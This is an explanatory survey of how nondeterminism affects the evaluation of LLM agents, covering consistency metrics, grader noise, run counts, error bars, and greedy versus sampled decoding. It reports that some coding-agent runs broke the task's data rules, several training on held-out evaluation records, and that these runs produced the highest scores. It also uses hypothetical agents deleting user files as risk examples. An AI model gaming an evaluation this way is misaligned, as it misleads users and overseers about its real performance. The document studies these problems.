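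Runs can also differ in the resources they use, such as money, time or number of calls. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by dividing each resource's standard deviation by its mean. They average these ratios and define resource consistency as exp(−average ratio). If each resource's standard deviation is half its mean, resource consistency is about 0.61.

### Intraclass correlation

Outcome consistency concerns one task at a time. The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which psychologists and medical researchers use to assess measurements, describes a whole set of tasks. It is the share of the variation in single results that comes from differences between tasks:

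ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between the tasks' success rates, and σ_w² is the average variance between runs of the same task.

An agent can average 50 percent on two benchmarks but have a different ICC on each. On the first, it has the same 50 percent chance of success on every task, so σ_b² is 0, σ_w² is 0.25, and the ICC is 0. On the second, it always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the other half. Repeated runs of a task never differ, so σ_w² is 0. Each task's success rate is 0.5 away from the average, so σ_b² is 0.5², or 0.25, and the ICC is 1.

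| Measure | Every task a coin flip | Half always succeed, half always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| pass@3 | 87.5% | 50% |
| pass^3 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Outcome consistency | 0 | 1 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0 | 1 |

Most benchmarks lie between these extremes. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, σ_b² is 1/12, σ_w² is 1/6 and the ICC is one third.

A tester can also use the ICC to work out how many runs to average. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the ICC to compare configurations of an agent, and treats it as the reliability of a single run. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of n runs is n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC). Reaching 0.8, a common target, takes 4(1 − ICC)/ICC runs, which is eight for an ICC of one third.

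The main weakness of the ICC is that it depends on the choice of tasks as much as on the agent. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on every task has an ICC of 0, like the coin flipper, because no task is harder for it than any other. The same problem affects human raters. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), pairs of raters agreed 83 to 100 percent of the time on whether the follow-up advice was appropriate, but the ICC was only 0.33 because nearly every answer was yes, leaving little variation to explain.

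### The GAIA and FRAMES study

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) applied the ICC to agents in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, using tests from October 2025. They used all 165 questions in the validation set of GAIA, which tests general assistants on reasoning, web search and file use at three levels of difficulty. They also drew 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, which require an agent to combine facts from several documents. Most agents answered every question 64 times. Another language model, o4-mini, marked the answers, and any attempt longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong.

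The GAIA results for two models with web search were as follows. The last column follows from the published figures for σ_b² and the ICC:

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | σ_b² | σ_w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.100 | 0.08 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.185 | 0.05 |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.119 | 0.06 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.187 | 0.06 |
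| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.019 | 0.04 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.160 | 0.09 |

At Level 3, GPT-5 had a higher ICC than GPT-4o because its success rates differed far more from one question to the next. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret this as a large improvement in consistency, but only the ratio improved. GPT-5 solved many more questions, but its results on a given question varied about twice as much as those of GPT-4o, which hardly varied because it failed almost every time. Outcome consistency would rank the models in the opposite order, at roughly 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for GPT-5.

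On FRAMES, GPT-5 with web search had the highest accuracy of the eight systems, 77 percent, and the lowest ICC, 0.50. GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 64 percent and the highest ICC, 0.74. The other six systems had ICCs between 0.62 and 0.71. GPT-5 was in fact less consistent here than GPT-4o with search, with a σ_w² of about 0.09 against 0.06.

Whether a gain in accuracy is real depends on how large it is compared with its margin of error. The team instead recommends trusting a gain only if the ICC rises too, but the ICC can rise while an agent becomes less consistent, as it did for GPT-5 at Level 3.

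The study also found that the ICC fell as the number of trials increased. For GPT-4o at Level 3, it was 0.428 with two trials, 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64. The team concludes that 8 to 16 trials are enough for Levels 1 and 2, and about 32 for Level 3. Much of the decline occurs because the formula includes chance differences between questions' average scores in σ_b². With only two trials per question, these averages differ even if the questions are equally hard. Subtracting σ_w² divided by the number of trials from σ_b² removes this error, so the estimate would stabilize with fewer trials.

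### Noise from the grader

When a language model grades the runs, some of the measured variation comes from the grader. To measure that part, testers can save a set of runs and grade them again. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) did this three times with 100 saved runs. The verdict changed on six runs with GPT-5-mini as the grader and on four with Gemini 3 Flash.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, compared this noise with the variation of whole runs. Their benchmark, from Apple, has 258 scenarios in which an agent reads images and operates simulated phone apps for a simulated user. Claude 4.5 Sonnet grades each run against five criteria, and the agent must meet all five. The team repeated the whole process three times for two agents, and separately graded one set of saved runs three times. The standard deviations of the success rate, in percentage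 points, were:

| Agent | Everything repeated | Only the grading repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The variances of independent sources add, so we can square these figures and subtract the grader's variance from the total. For GPT-5.4, the total variance is 1.46 and the grader's share is 0.90, or about 60 percent. For Kimi, the grader's variance is larger than the total, which is impossible because the total includes it. Three repeats are too few for this calculation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. The grader's noise may be as large as the agent's, but we can't tell from these figures how the total divides between them.

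The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that sampling new answers produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variation as grading the same answers again. It used three different models as graders, and combining their marks probably averaged out some of the grading noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked model graders each question 50 times and found that taking a majority vote helps, but that going beyond about 20 votes adds little.

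Repeated grading cannot reveal a grader that is consistently too strict or lenient. When Ma and colleagues had three experts label 100 runs, the experts' majority passed 44, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet, as the grader, passed 34. Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded in 48.8 percent of scenarios when Claude 4.5 Sonnet graded it and 58.5 percent when Qwen 3.5-397B did. The ranking of the agents barely changed, so the choice of grader matters less for comparing agents than for judging whether one is good enough to use.

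Some benchmarks avoid model graders. *One Success Isn't Reliability* compares the final state of a database with the expected state, so grading the same run again always gives the same verdict. But it counts a crashed test or a failed connection as an unsuccessful run, so part of the measured inconsistency may come from the test setup.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose a new version of an agent scores 2 points higher on a benchmark than the old one. To find out whether the gain is real, we can run the whole benchmark several times with each version and compare the averages.

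If σ is the standard deviation between complete runs of the benchmark and each agent is run n times, each agent's average score has a standard deviation of σ/√n. When two agents are compared, the variances of their averages add, so the difference between the averages has a standard deviation, or standard error, of σ√(2/n).

By the usual convention, testers accept a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Two equally good agents would differ by that much only 5 percent of the time. But a true gain of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only half the time, because the measured gain is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To detect the gain 80 percent of the time, the true gain Δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

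Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

Bjarnason and colleagues use this formula with a σ of 1.5 points, the median in their tests of coding agents. Reliably detecting a gain of 2 points takes 15.7 × 0.5625 = 8.8, or about 9 runs per agent. Detecting a gain of 1 point takes 15.7 × 2.25 = 35.3, or about 36, since halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. With a single run of each agent, only gains of about 6 points or more would be reliably detectable.

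The number of runs needed depends heavily on σ. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 8 runs if σ is 0.7 points, the lowest value the team observed, and 51 if it is 1.8 points, the highest. Testers who estimate σ from only three runs could be badly wrong about how many they need.

A team that cares about reliability may want to compare which tasks each version of an agent solves consistently, rather than average scores. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as consistently solved only if every run succeeds, and compares two versions with McNemar's test, which depends only on the tasks whose status changed. If a new version gains 12 consistently solved tasks and loses 4, the test statistic is (|12 − 4| − 1)² / (12 + 4) = 3.1. This is below the usual threshold of 3.84, so the improvement could still be luck.

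### Repeats are not new tasks

Nine runs of a 500-task benchmark produce 4,500 results but cover only 500 tasks. These results can show that one agent is better on those tasks. To conclude that it is better at that kind of work in general, we have to treat the tasks as a sample from a larger population, and repeated runs add no tasks to that sample.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked out the consequences for language models, with methods that social scientists had long used. With N tasks and K runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

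SE = √[(σ_b² + σ_w²/K) / N]

More runs shrink only the second term. If the success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs cut the variance of the average by a third compared with one run, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Treating all N × K results as independent is a common mistake that can make the standard error too small. Take the two benchmarks that average 50 percent, each with 50 tasks and 20 runs per task. Treating the 1,000 results as independent gives a standard error of √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 points, for both. This is correct for the coin flips, where a repeat is as informative as a new task. On the other benchmark, every repeat of a task gives the same result, so the 1,000 results contain no more information than 50, and the correct standard error is √(0.25/50), or 7.1 points.

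In general, the correct standard error is √(1 + (K − 1) × ICC) times the naive one. The difference can be large. The GAIA and FRAMES study prints a formula that pools all trials. For GPT-5's 3,200 answers on FRAMES, that formula would give a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, but the interval in the study's results table, 68.9 to 85.8 percent, is almost six times as wide. Its width matches a calculation based on the averages for the 50 questions, which is the right method.

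Averaging the runs of each task first, and then calculating the standard error from those averages, is the simplest remedy. Clustered standard errors do the same job and also work when groups differ in size. If s is one result, s̄ the overall average and n the total number of results, then

SE² = (1/n²) × Σ over groups of [Σ (s − s̄)]²

Within each group, the formula adds up the deviations before squaring them. Unrelated deviations tend to cancel, but if results in a group tend to rise and fall together, their deviations reinforce each other and the standard error grows.

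The groups can also consist of related questions. Miller's largest example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where clustering by passage made the standard error three times as large. *evalci* (2026), a statistics library, cites this factor of three in connection with repeated answers, but the factor comes from questions that share a passage. An agent benchmark can have both kinds of dependence, for instance when it repeats each coding task and many tasks come from the same project. Each group should then be a project, including all its tasks and their repeats.

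Miller also gives a sample-size formula that includes the choice of tasks. In one example, two agents each answer 198 questions. Answering every question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even with unlimited repeats, it would still be 6.6 points. Under the same assumptions, a benchmark of 500 tasks could never reliably detect a general improvement of less than about 4 points, while nine runs are enough to detect a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks themselves. (Miller's assumptions imply a correlation of one third between the two agents' success rates, not one half as the text states. A higher correlation would lower these limits.)

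Testers who want an accurate average from a fixed number of runs should spread them over as many tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68 percent lower than 400 runs spread over 10, if the variance between tasks (σ_b²) is five times the variance between runs of the same task (σ_w²). An operator who wants to know whether one particular task is safe to hand over should instead run that task many times, since four runs reveal little about it, however many other tasks the benchmark contains.

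Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the number of runs needed. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance rounds to 0 or 1. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, and repeating it no longer helps. Lowering the temperature also means testing a different agent from the one that will run at the normal temperature.

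These error bars all rely on averages following a normal distribution, an approximation that works well for large benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. In the extreme case, an agent that passes all 20 of its tests gets a standard error of zero, as though it could never fail.

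## How does one different token lead to a different outcome?

A changed token becomes part of the input for everything the model writes afterwards. In a chat, the result is often just a differently worded answer, but an agent's actions also determine what it reads next. Hydari and Iqbal describe each round of the agent loop as a chain:

state → model output → action → observation → new state

The state is all the information the agent has at that moment, and the observation is whatever the action returns.

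A difference between two runs can disappear along this chain. Two outputs may give different explanations but contain the same tool call, or two different searches may return the same file. If both the action and the observation differ, the runs continue from different information. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support example, a few tokens determine whether the agent looks up an order or escalates the case to a human. The order's details may settle the dispute, but the agent reads them only if it looks up the order.

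### Ten rounds of 500 coding tasks

In the largest study of this effect, Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. For each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, an agent must resolve a reported issue in a software project, and automated tests check the result.

The team used three models with downloadable weights: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for use in coding agents; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds, a minimal one called nano-agent that the team wrote and a richer one called R2E-Gym that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used in training. The team ran each combination of model and scaffold through all 500 tasks ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature zero. A run averaged about 31 tool calls.

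The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between rounds:

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
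| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within each combination, the best round beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for instance, solved 21.4 percent of the tasks in one round and 26.4 percent in another. A developer who tested the model once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a five-point improvement.

Temperature zero did not reduce the standard deviation of the scores in any of the six pairs, and in four it was higher. Ten rounds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and none of the increases is large enough to rule out chance. The scores were no steadier probably because the greedy runs also split near the start, due to the numerical differences described earlier, so nearly the whole run could still differ.

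Greedy decoding lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4 to 20.4 percent in nano-agent and by even more in R2E-Gym, while the other two models' rates hardly changed. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. Hydari and Iqbal mention that greedy decoding can also make text repetitive. We can't tell from the success rates alone whether the loss of exploration or the repetition matters more here.

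An agent can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on another. At its recommended temperature in R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of tasks on a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5 percent in all five (pass^5). It would therefore both succeed and fail at least once in five attempts on about 37 percent of the tasks. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5 percent, a pass@5 of 76.2 percent and a pass^5 of 49.1 percent. Retrying helped most at temperature zero, where there is no sampling. In that setting, Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym went from 35.4 percent with one attempt to about 60 percent with five.

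Many individual tasks also change result between rounds, even though the total score varies little. If an agent solves a task with probability p, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one result. If results on different tasks are independent, the expected number of tasks that change between two rounds is therefore twice the variance of the total. A standard deviation of 1.5 points is 7.5 tasks out of 500, which gives 2 × 7.5², or about 112 changed tasks. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a smaller case, in which the baseline agent attempted the same 100 tasks twice at temperature zero and solved 88 the first time and 91 the second. It lost six tasks and gained nine, so 15 results changed although the total rose by only three.

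### Where two runs split

Bjarnason and colleagues also located the first token at which two runs of the same task differed, counting from the end of the shared prompt. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B in the same scaffold, the medians were token 9 and token 32. These medians cover only pairs of runs that diverged. If every token were equally likely to cause the split, DeepSWE-preview's medians would imply a chance of about 13 percent per token at temperature 1 and 1.2 percent at temperature zero. At both temperatures, the runs usually split within the first 1 percent of their length.

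In one case, Qwen3-32B attempted the same coding task twice in nano-agent at temperature zero. The task involved Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its Paginator class, which divides long lists into pages. The agent had to add a method that lets programmers loop over the pages directly. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical in both runs. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

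The first run then searched a single file, whose location it had assumed, while the second searched the whole directory. The first run's assumption was right, but it inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax, and the task failed. The second run examined the code more carefully, found the right place and succeeded.

Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a small difference that cascaded into opposite outcomes. The two runs are consistent with that account but can't establish it, because the first run had already found the right file when it made the mistake that caused it to fail. It might have put the method in the right place on another attempt. Measuring the effect of token 94 would require restarting many runs from that point, half with each wording, and comparing their success rates. If the rates were equal, the wording would be only the first visible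 difference between two runs that could each have succeeded or failed.

### When differences disappear and when they grow

*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes an experiment closer to this design, in which several model agents discuss a question and reach a decision. The study followed 15 discussions that had branched at a near-tie between two tokens. The text remained different in all 15, but only four branches changed an agent's stated preferences or a decision, and only three changed the final decision. Sixteen replays without a branch reproduced every later output exactly, so the branches caused the differences. The researchers selected these cases, so three in 15 does not estimate how often a flipped token changes the final decision in general.

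Different wording with the same result is also common in agents that use tools. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* gave six models 19 office-type tasks, ten times each at temperature 1. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models. Fewer than 5 percent of the final messages matched exactly. The order of tool calls was much more stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The settings within the calls scored 0.69.

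Variation in these settings had no clear relation to success. It was often harmless, as when an agent entered "Alice" instead of "alice" in a search that ignores capital letters. Variation in which tools the agent called was more clearly linked to failure. Agents completed 90 percent of runs correctly when the order of tools was stable and 61 percent when it was not. The result about settings may not hold for destructive actions, where a setting may be the name of the folder to delete.

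Differences are also less likely to grow in short tasks with few tools. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested agents that could only search for documents, open them and answer a question. In a small trial with 20 questions and five runs of each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took essentially one path per question at temperature zero. At temperature 0.7 they averaged about two, with the same accuracy.

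Even on long tasks, runs of similar length can involve quite different work. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that Claude took a similar number of steps each time it repaired the same program, but the repairs had little in common. Across models and tasks, variation in the number of steps was almost unrelated to variation in the commands or the final code.

Differences between runs grow when they change the information the agent has. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) matched successful and failed runs of the same web task at states they shared, then looked for the step where the failed run went wrong. For most agents, the most common error was opening the wrong item's page, which accounted for 33 to 79 percent of these errors. Everything the agent then reads on that page is about the wrong item. Some runs failed because the agent committed to an answer before gathering the necessary evidence.

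Two agents can follow exactly the same path and still disagree at the last step, so an early split is not always responsible for different outcomes. *Divergent Paths* (2026) examined agents that question simulated patients and then make a diagnosis. It kept the evidence from each run fixed and resampled only the final diagnosis, ten times. For weaker models, the diagnosis was close to a coin flip in a substantial minority of runs.

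### Variation from the environment

The observation in Hydari and Iqbal's chain depends on the outside world as well as on the action, so two identical tool calls can return different results even with a fixed seed. A refund agent that checks the date may find the return period still open on Monday and over on Tuesday. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the variation at temperature zero to both the serving software and the environment, but their scores do not separate the two.

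Live websites are especially hard to hold constant. *WebForge* (2026) reports that 12 percent of a sample of tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, expired within a year. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that sites may show a test meant to block automated visitors, which can interfere with a run whatever the agent does. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which presents a model that operates a web browser, updates time-sensitive tasks before testing and averages three runs. Updating the tasks keeps them valid, but the pages can still change between runs.

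When tasks have time limits, an agent that works equally well in two runs may fail one of them only because it took slightly longer. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, addressed this in version 4.0. Its developers ran the tasks with ample time, processors and memory to find settings that no longer affected the scores, then gave every task an eight-hour limit. Timeouts and errors became less frequent, although the time Claude Sonnet 5 needed still varied widely.

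An agent's environment also includes people, and many benchmarks use a second language model to play the customer, whose replies add more variation. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks from τ-bench and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Success rates across repeated rounds with the same customer model had standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.5 points, so the choice of customer model probably affected the success rate more than chance did.

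Seshadri and colleagues then had people play the customer on 18 of these tasks. On the tasks that the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded 31 percent of the time with participants from the United States. Five failures with one simulated customer therefore did not mean that the agent would always fail. Some of the gap between 0 and 31 percent may be luck, since an agent with a true success rate of 20 percent on a task would still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time.

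Testers can also vary the customer's messages on purpose. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) uses a language model to find the customer message where a different reply with the same intention would most change the agent's behavior. The test then branches at that message, which avoids running variations whose effects are likely to disappear.

### Longer tasks and newer models

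Bjarnason and colleagues studied only coding tasks and three open-weight models, none of which solved more than about 64 percent of the tasks. Newer agents do much better on such work. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites one that succeeded in 97.8 percent of its attempts at a sample from a related benchmark. Outcomes can hardly vary when an agent almost always succeeds, so the figures in the table above don't apply to such agents.

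Both scaffolds in the study also kept the full history of a run in the prompt. Many agents in everyday use shorten a long history, often by replacing older parts with a summary. This could remove a trivial difference between two runs or drop an important fact from only one of them. Bjarnason and colleagues left the effect of shortening to later work. *EvoWeb* (2026) tested agents that shortened their history while handling ten successive requests to change a web application. Over three rounds, the strongest of three GPT 5.6 models averaged 0.622 with a standard deviation of 0.007, and the weakest averaged 0.277 with a standard deviation of 0.043. Three rounds are few, and without a comparison that keeps the full history, these figures don't show what effect the shortening had.

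Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to vary more, and Mehta found this pattern in the paths agents take. Across 200 questions with ten runs each, questions that took more steps also produced more distinct sequences of actions, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.74 depending on the model. Longer runs have more points where they can diverge, and harder questions probably also take more steps.

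Outcomes need not follow the same pattern. Suppose every step has a 1 percent chance of ruining the task. An agent then succeeds 90 percent of the time on tasks of ten steps, 50 percent on tasks of 69 steps and 5 percent on tasks of 300 steps. Results are least consistent on the 69-step tasks. On the longest tasks, the runs may all take different paths, but nearly all fail.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks of four lengths. Average scores for software tasks, with credit for partial completion, fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest, while scores for document processing barely changed. For the strongest models, the variance of success was at least 2.37 times as high on long tasks as on short ones. However, they calculated this variance across different tasks, not across repeated runs of one task. It can also rise just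 because the average success rate falls. A drop from 90 to 50 percent makes the pass-or-fail variance 2.8 times as high.

More direct evidence comes from Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (September 2026), who gave coding agents a program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it, with up to 40 experiments per run. Three agents, each with two models, did this 52 times under the same settings. A program's score was the chance that it ranked a late flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.715, and the six combinations of agent and model averaged between 0.736 and 0.746. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination was 0.0107, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst averages. Rerunning a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002, so nearly all of the variation came from differences in the programs the agents wrote.

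Ten of the 312 runs also broke the instructions' rules on data, five of them by training on records reserved for evaluation. All 52 runs that combined the agent Hermes with the model GLM-5.3 Flash had the same instructions, but five broke the rules. The seven highest scores in the study came from runs that broke the rules, so a user who kept the best-scoring program would have chosen a program from one of those runs.

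## What does reproducible decoding guarantee?

Suppose an operator has achieved bitwise reproducibility by using batch-invariant kernels and fixing the model version, hardware and software. The operator can then reproduce any past output by giving the model exactly the same input, and the same seed if the run was sampled.

### Replays, regression tests and audits

Exact repetition is most useful after an incident. Suppose an agent deleted a customer's folder at step 40 of a run. An investigator can give the model the logged prompts and tool results, and the model will issue the same deletion. The scaffold returns the recorded results instead of executing the commands, so the replay does no damage. The investigator can look at the probabilities at that step, or remove one line of the prompt and run the step again. If the deletion disappears, the investigator needs reproducible arithmetic to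 tell whether removing the line prevented it or the scores merely rounded differently.

The investigator still has to be careful about concluding that the line caused the deletion. If the deletion had a probability of 51 percent and the alternative 49, almost any edit could change the decision, including an irrelevant one. Also trying several irrelevant edits would show how easily the decision changes.

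A regression test reruns recorded cases after a change to a program, to check that the change didn't break anything. Suppose a team rewrites the code that stores an agent's history and intends to leave the prompt as it was. If outputs are reproducible, any difference on a recorded case means the rewrite altered something. If they aren't, the team has to decide whether each difference is noise. Exact comparison is less useful when the team changes the model or the standing instructions, because much of the wording will change anyway, and the team has to compare success rates instead.

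Audits work similarly. If a company reports that a certain model produced a certain command from a certain prompt, an auditor with access to the weights can repeat the computation. A match supports the company's account, and a mismatch means something in the log is wrong or missing. Joshi and colleagues criticize deterministic inference but accept all three uses and add some kinds of reinforcement learning to the list.

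### What stays open

With reproducible decoding, an agent that misreads "archive the old invoices" as an instruction to delete them will make the same mistake in every replay, which makes the mistake easier to study but no less likely.

The guarantee also holds only when the input is identical, character for character. A live agent rarely receives the same input twice, because its prompt may include the date, the contents of a folder and whatever the user typed. The next section covers how much behavior changes when the input changes slightly.

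A single output also doesn't show what else the model was likely to do. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token whether its probability is 51 percent or 99.9 percent, and the resulting text looks the same. A log of the token probabilities helps, but it covers only the path that the run took. An agent might make the same deletion after any of hundreds of differently worded explanations, each improbable, and a log of one path doesn't give their combined probability. The practical way to estimate that total is to sample many runs and count how many include the deletion.

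### A command with a 3 percent chance and one with 51 percent

Suppose an agent has to free disk space and can either delete old backups or move them elsewhere. For simplicity, assume that these are the only options and that a single token determines the choice. The model assigns deletion a probability of 3 percent in context A and 51 percent in context B, where the folder has a different name.

With two options, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T. The odds of deletion in context B are 51 to 49. At a temperature of 0.1, they become (51/49)¹⁰, or 1.49 to 1, which is a probability of 60 percent. The other figures follow in the same way:

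| Temperature | Deletions in context A | Deletions in context B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 3% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 52% |
| 0.1 | practically none | 60% |
| 0 (greedy) | none | 100% |

In context A, the agent deletes the backups 3 times in 100 at temperature 1 and never under greedy decoding. In context B, it deletes them every time under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding changes every probability below one half to 0 and every probability above one half to 1.

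Whether this lowers the overall failure rate depends on how often each context occurs. If w is the share of decisions that fall in context B, greedy decoding deletes the backups in a share w of all decisions. Sampling at temperature 1 deletes them in a share

0.03 × (1 − w) + 0.51 × w = 0.03 + 0.48w

Greedy decoding and sampling have equal failure rates when w, the share of decisions that fall in context B, is 0.03/0.52, or about 5.8 percent. If w is 1 percent, greedy decoding is safer, failing 1 percent of the time while sampling fails 3.5 percent of the time. If w is 20 percent, greedy decoding is more dangerous, failing 20 percent of the time while sampling fails 12.6 percent of the time. The coding agents in the previous section also did not fail noticeably less often with greedy decoding.

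Greedy decoding also changes how failures are distributed. If 1,000 users run the agent with identical input in context B, all 1,000 lose their backups under greedy decoding, compared with about 510 under sampling. In context A, nobody loses them under greedy decoding and about 30 do under sampling. A greedy failure is easier to catch if the tester thinks to try context B, since one run is certain to reveal it, while a single sampled run of context A misses the deletion 97 times out of 100.

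Under greedy decoding, a small change in the input can have a large effect near the 50 percent threshold. If an edit to the prompt raises the probability of deletion from 49 to 51 percent, the failure rate rises by two percentage points under sampling, but from 0 to 100 percent under greedy decoding.

With more than two options, greedy decoding can choose an action whose probability is below one half. If a model gives deleting the files 40 percent, moving them 35 percent and asking the user 25 percent, greedy decoding deletes them every time, although most sampled runs would not. Greedy decoding can also miss the action the model takes most often in sampled runs, because a command can be written in more than one way. If two equivalent delete commands begin with different tokens that each have 30 percent, and a question to the user has 40 percent, greedy decoding always asks, although 60 percent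 of sampled runs delete.

### Is nondeterminism a defect?

Thinking Machines Lab wants providers to treat nondeterministic inference as a bug and fix it. Its post on the subject begins by calling reproducibility "a bedrock of scientific progress" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). The lab also published code for its solution (Willison, 2025).

Joshi and colleagues disagree, arguing that a language model is a probability distribution over texts, so a test that records one text per prompt discards most of the information. In their view, bitwise reproducibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing how a model behaves. A sampled system can have a stable failure rate even though its texts differ, and a deterministic one can return a harmless text even when much of the distribution is harmful. They want providers to offer both deterministic and sampled decoding, and testers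 to sample each prompt several times and report how the results vary.

Much of this disagreement comes from equating greedy decoding with the deterministic inference that batch-invariant kernels are meant to provide, as Joshi and colleagues do. The kernels only compute the scores, and a separate step picks the token, so making the scores reproducible removes accidental variation but not the deliberate variation from sampling. A tester with reproducible scores can still sample context A at temperature 1 with 1,000 different seeds, find about 30 deletions, and replay any of them exactly.

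Leaving the arithmetic noisy would not reveal hidden risks either. Rounding differences can reverse a near-tie, but in context A the delete command's score trails by about 3.5 points, far more than rounding normally shifts it. The criticism by Joshi and colleagues applies better to the common practice of testing a model with one greedy answer per prompt, which can miss the same risks even on a server whose arithmetic varies.

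### One greedy answer against eight samples

Part of their argument about safety doesn't depend on experiments. If 1 percent of a model's sampled answers to a request are harmful, the pass@k formula gives about a 15 percent chance that at least one of 16 independent samples is harmful. If the greedy answer is harmless, a test that uses only greedy decoding will detect no risk for that request, however common harmful samples are.

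How much risk greedy tests miss in practice is an empirical question. Joshi and colleagues compared seven models on standard collections of harmful requests. For each request, they set one greedy answer against eight sampled ones, and counted the sampled set as a failure if any of the eight was harmful. They sampled at moderate temperatures, such as 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9. Their results were as follows:

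| Model | Greedy answer harmful | Failure with eight samples | Difference | Share of failures that the greedy test misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | 52% | 70% | 18 points | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19% | 45% | 26 points | 58% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 13% | 40% | 27 points | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | 26 points | 81% |
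| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 points | 89% |

Taken at face value, a greedy test of the last model would find 3 failures per 100 requests and miss another 25.

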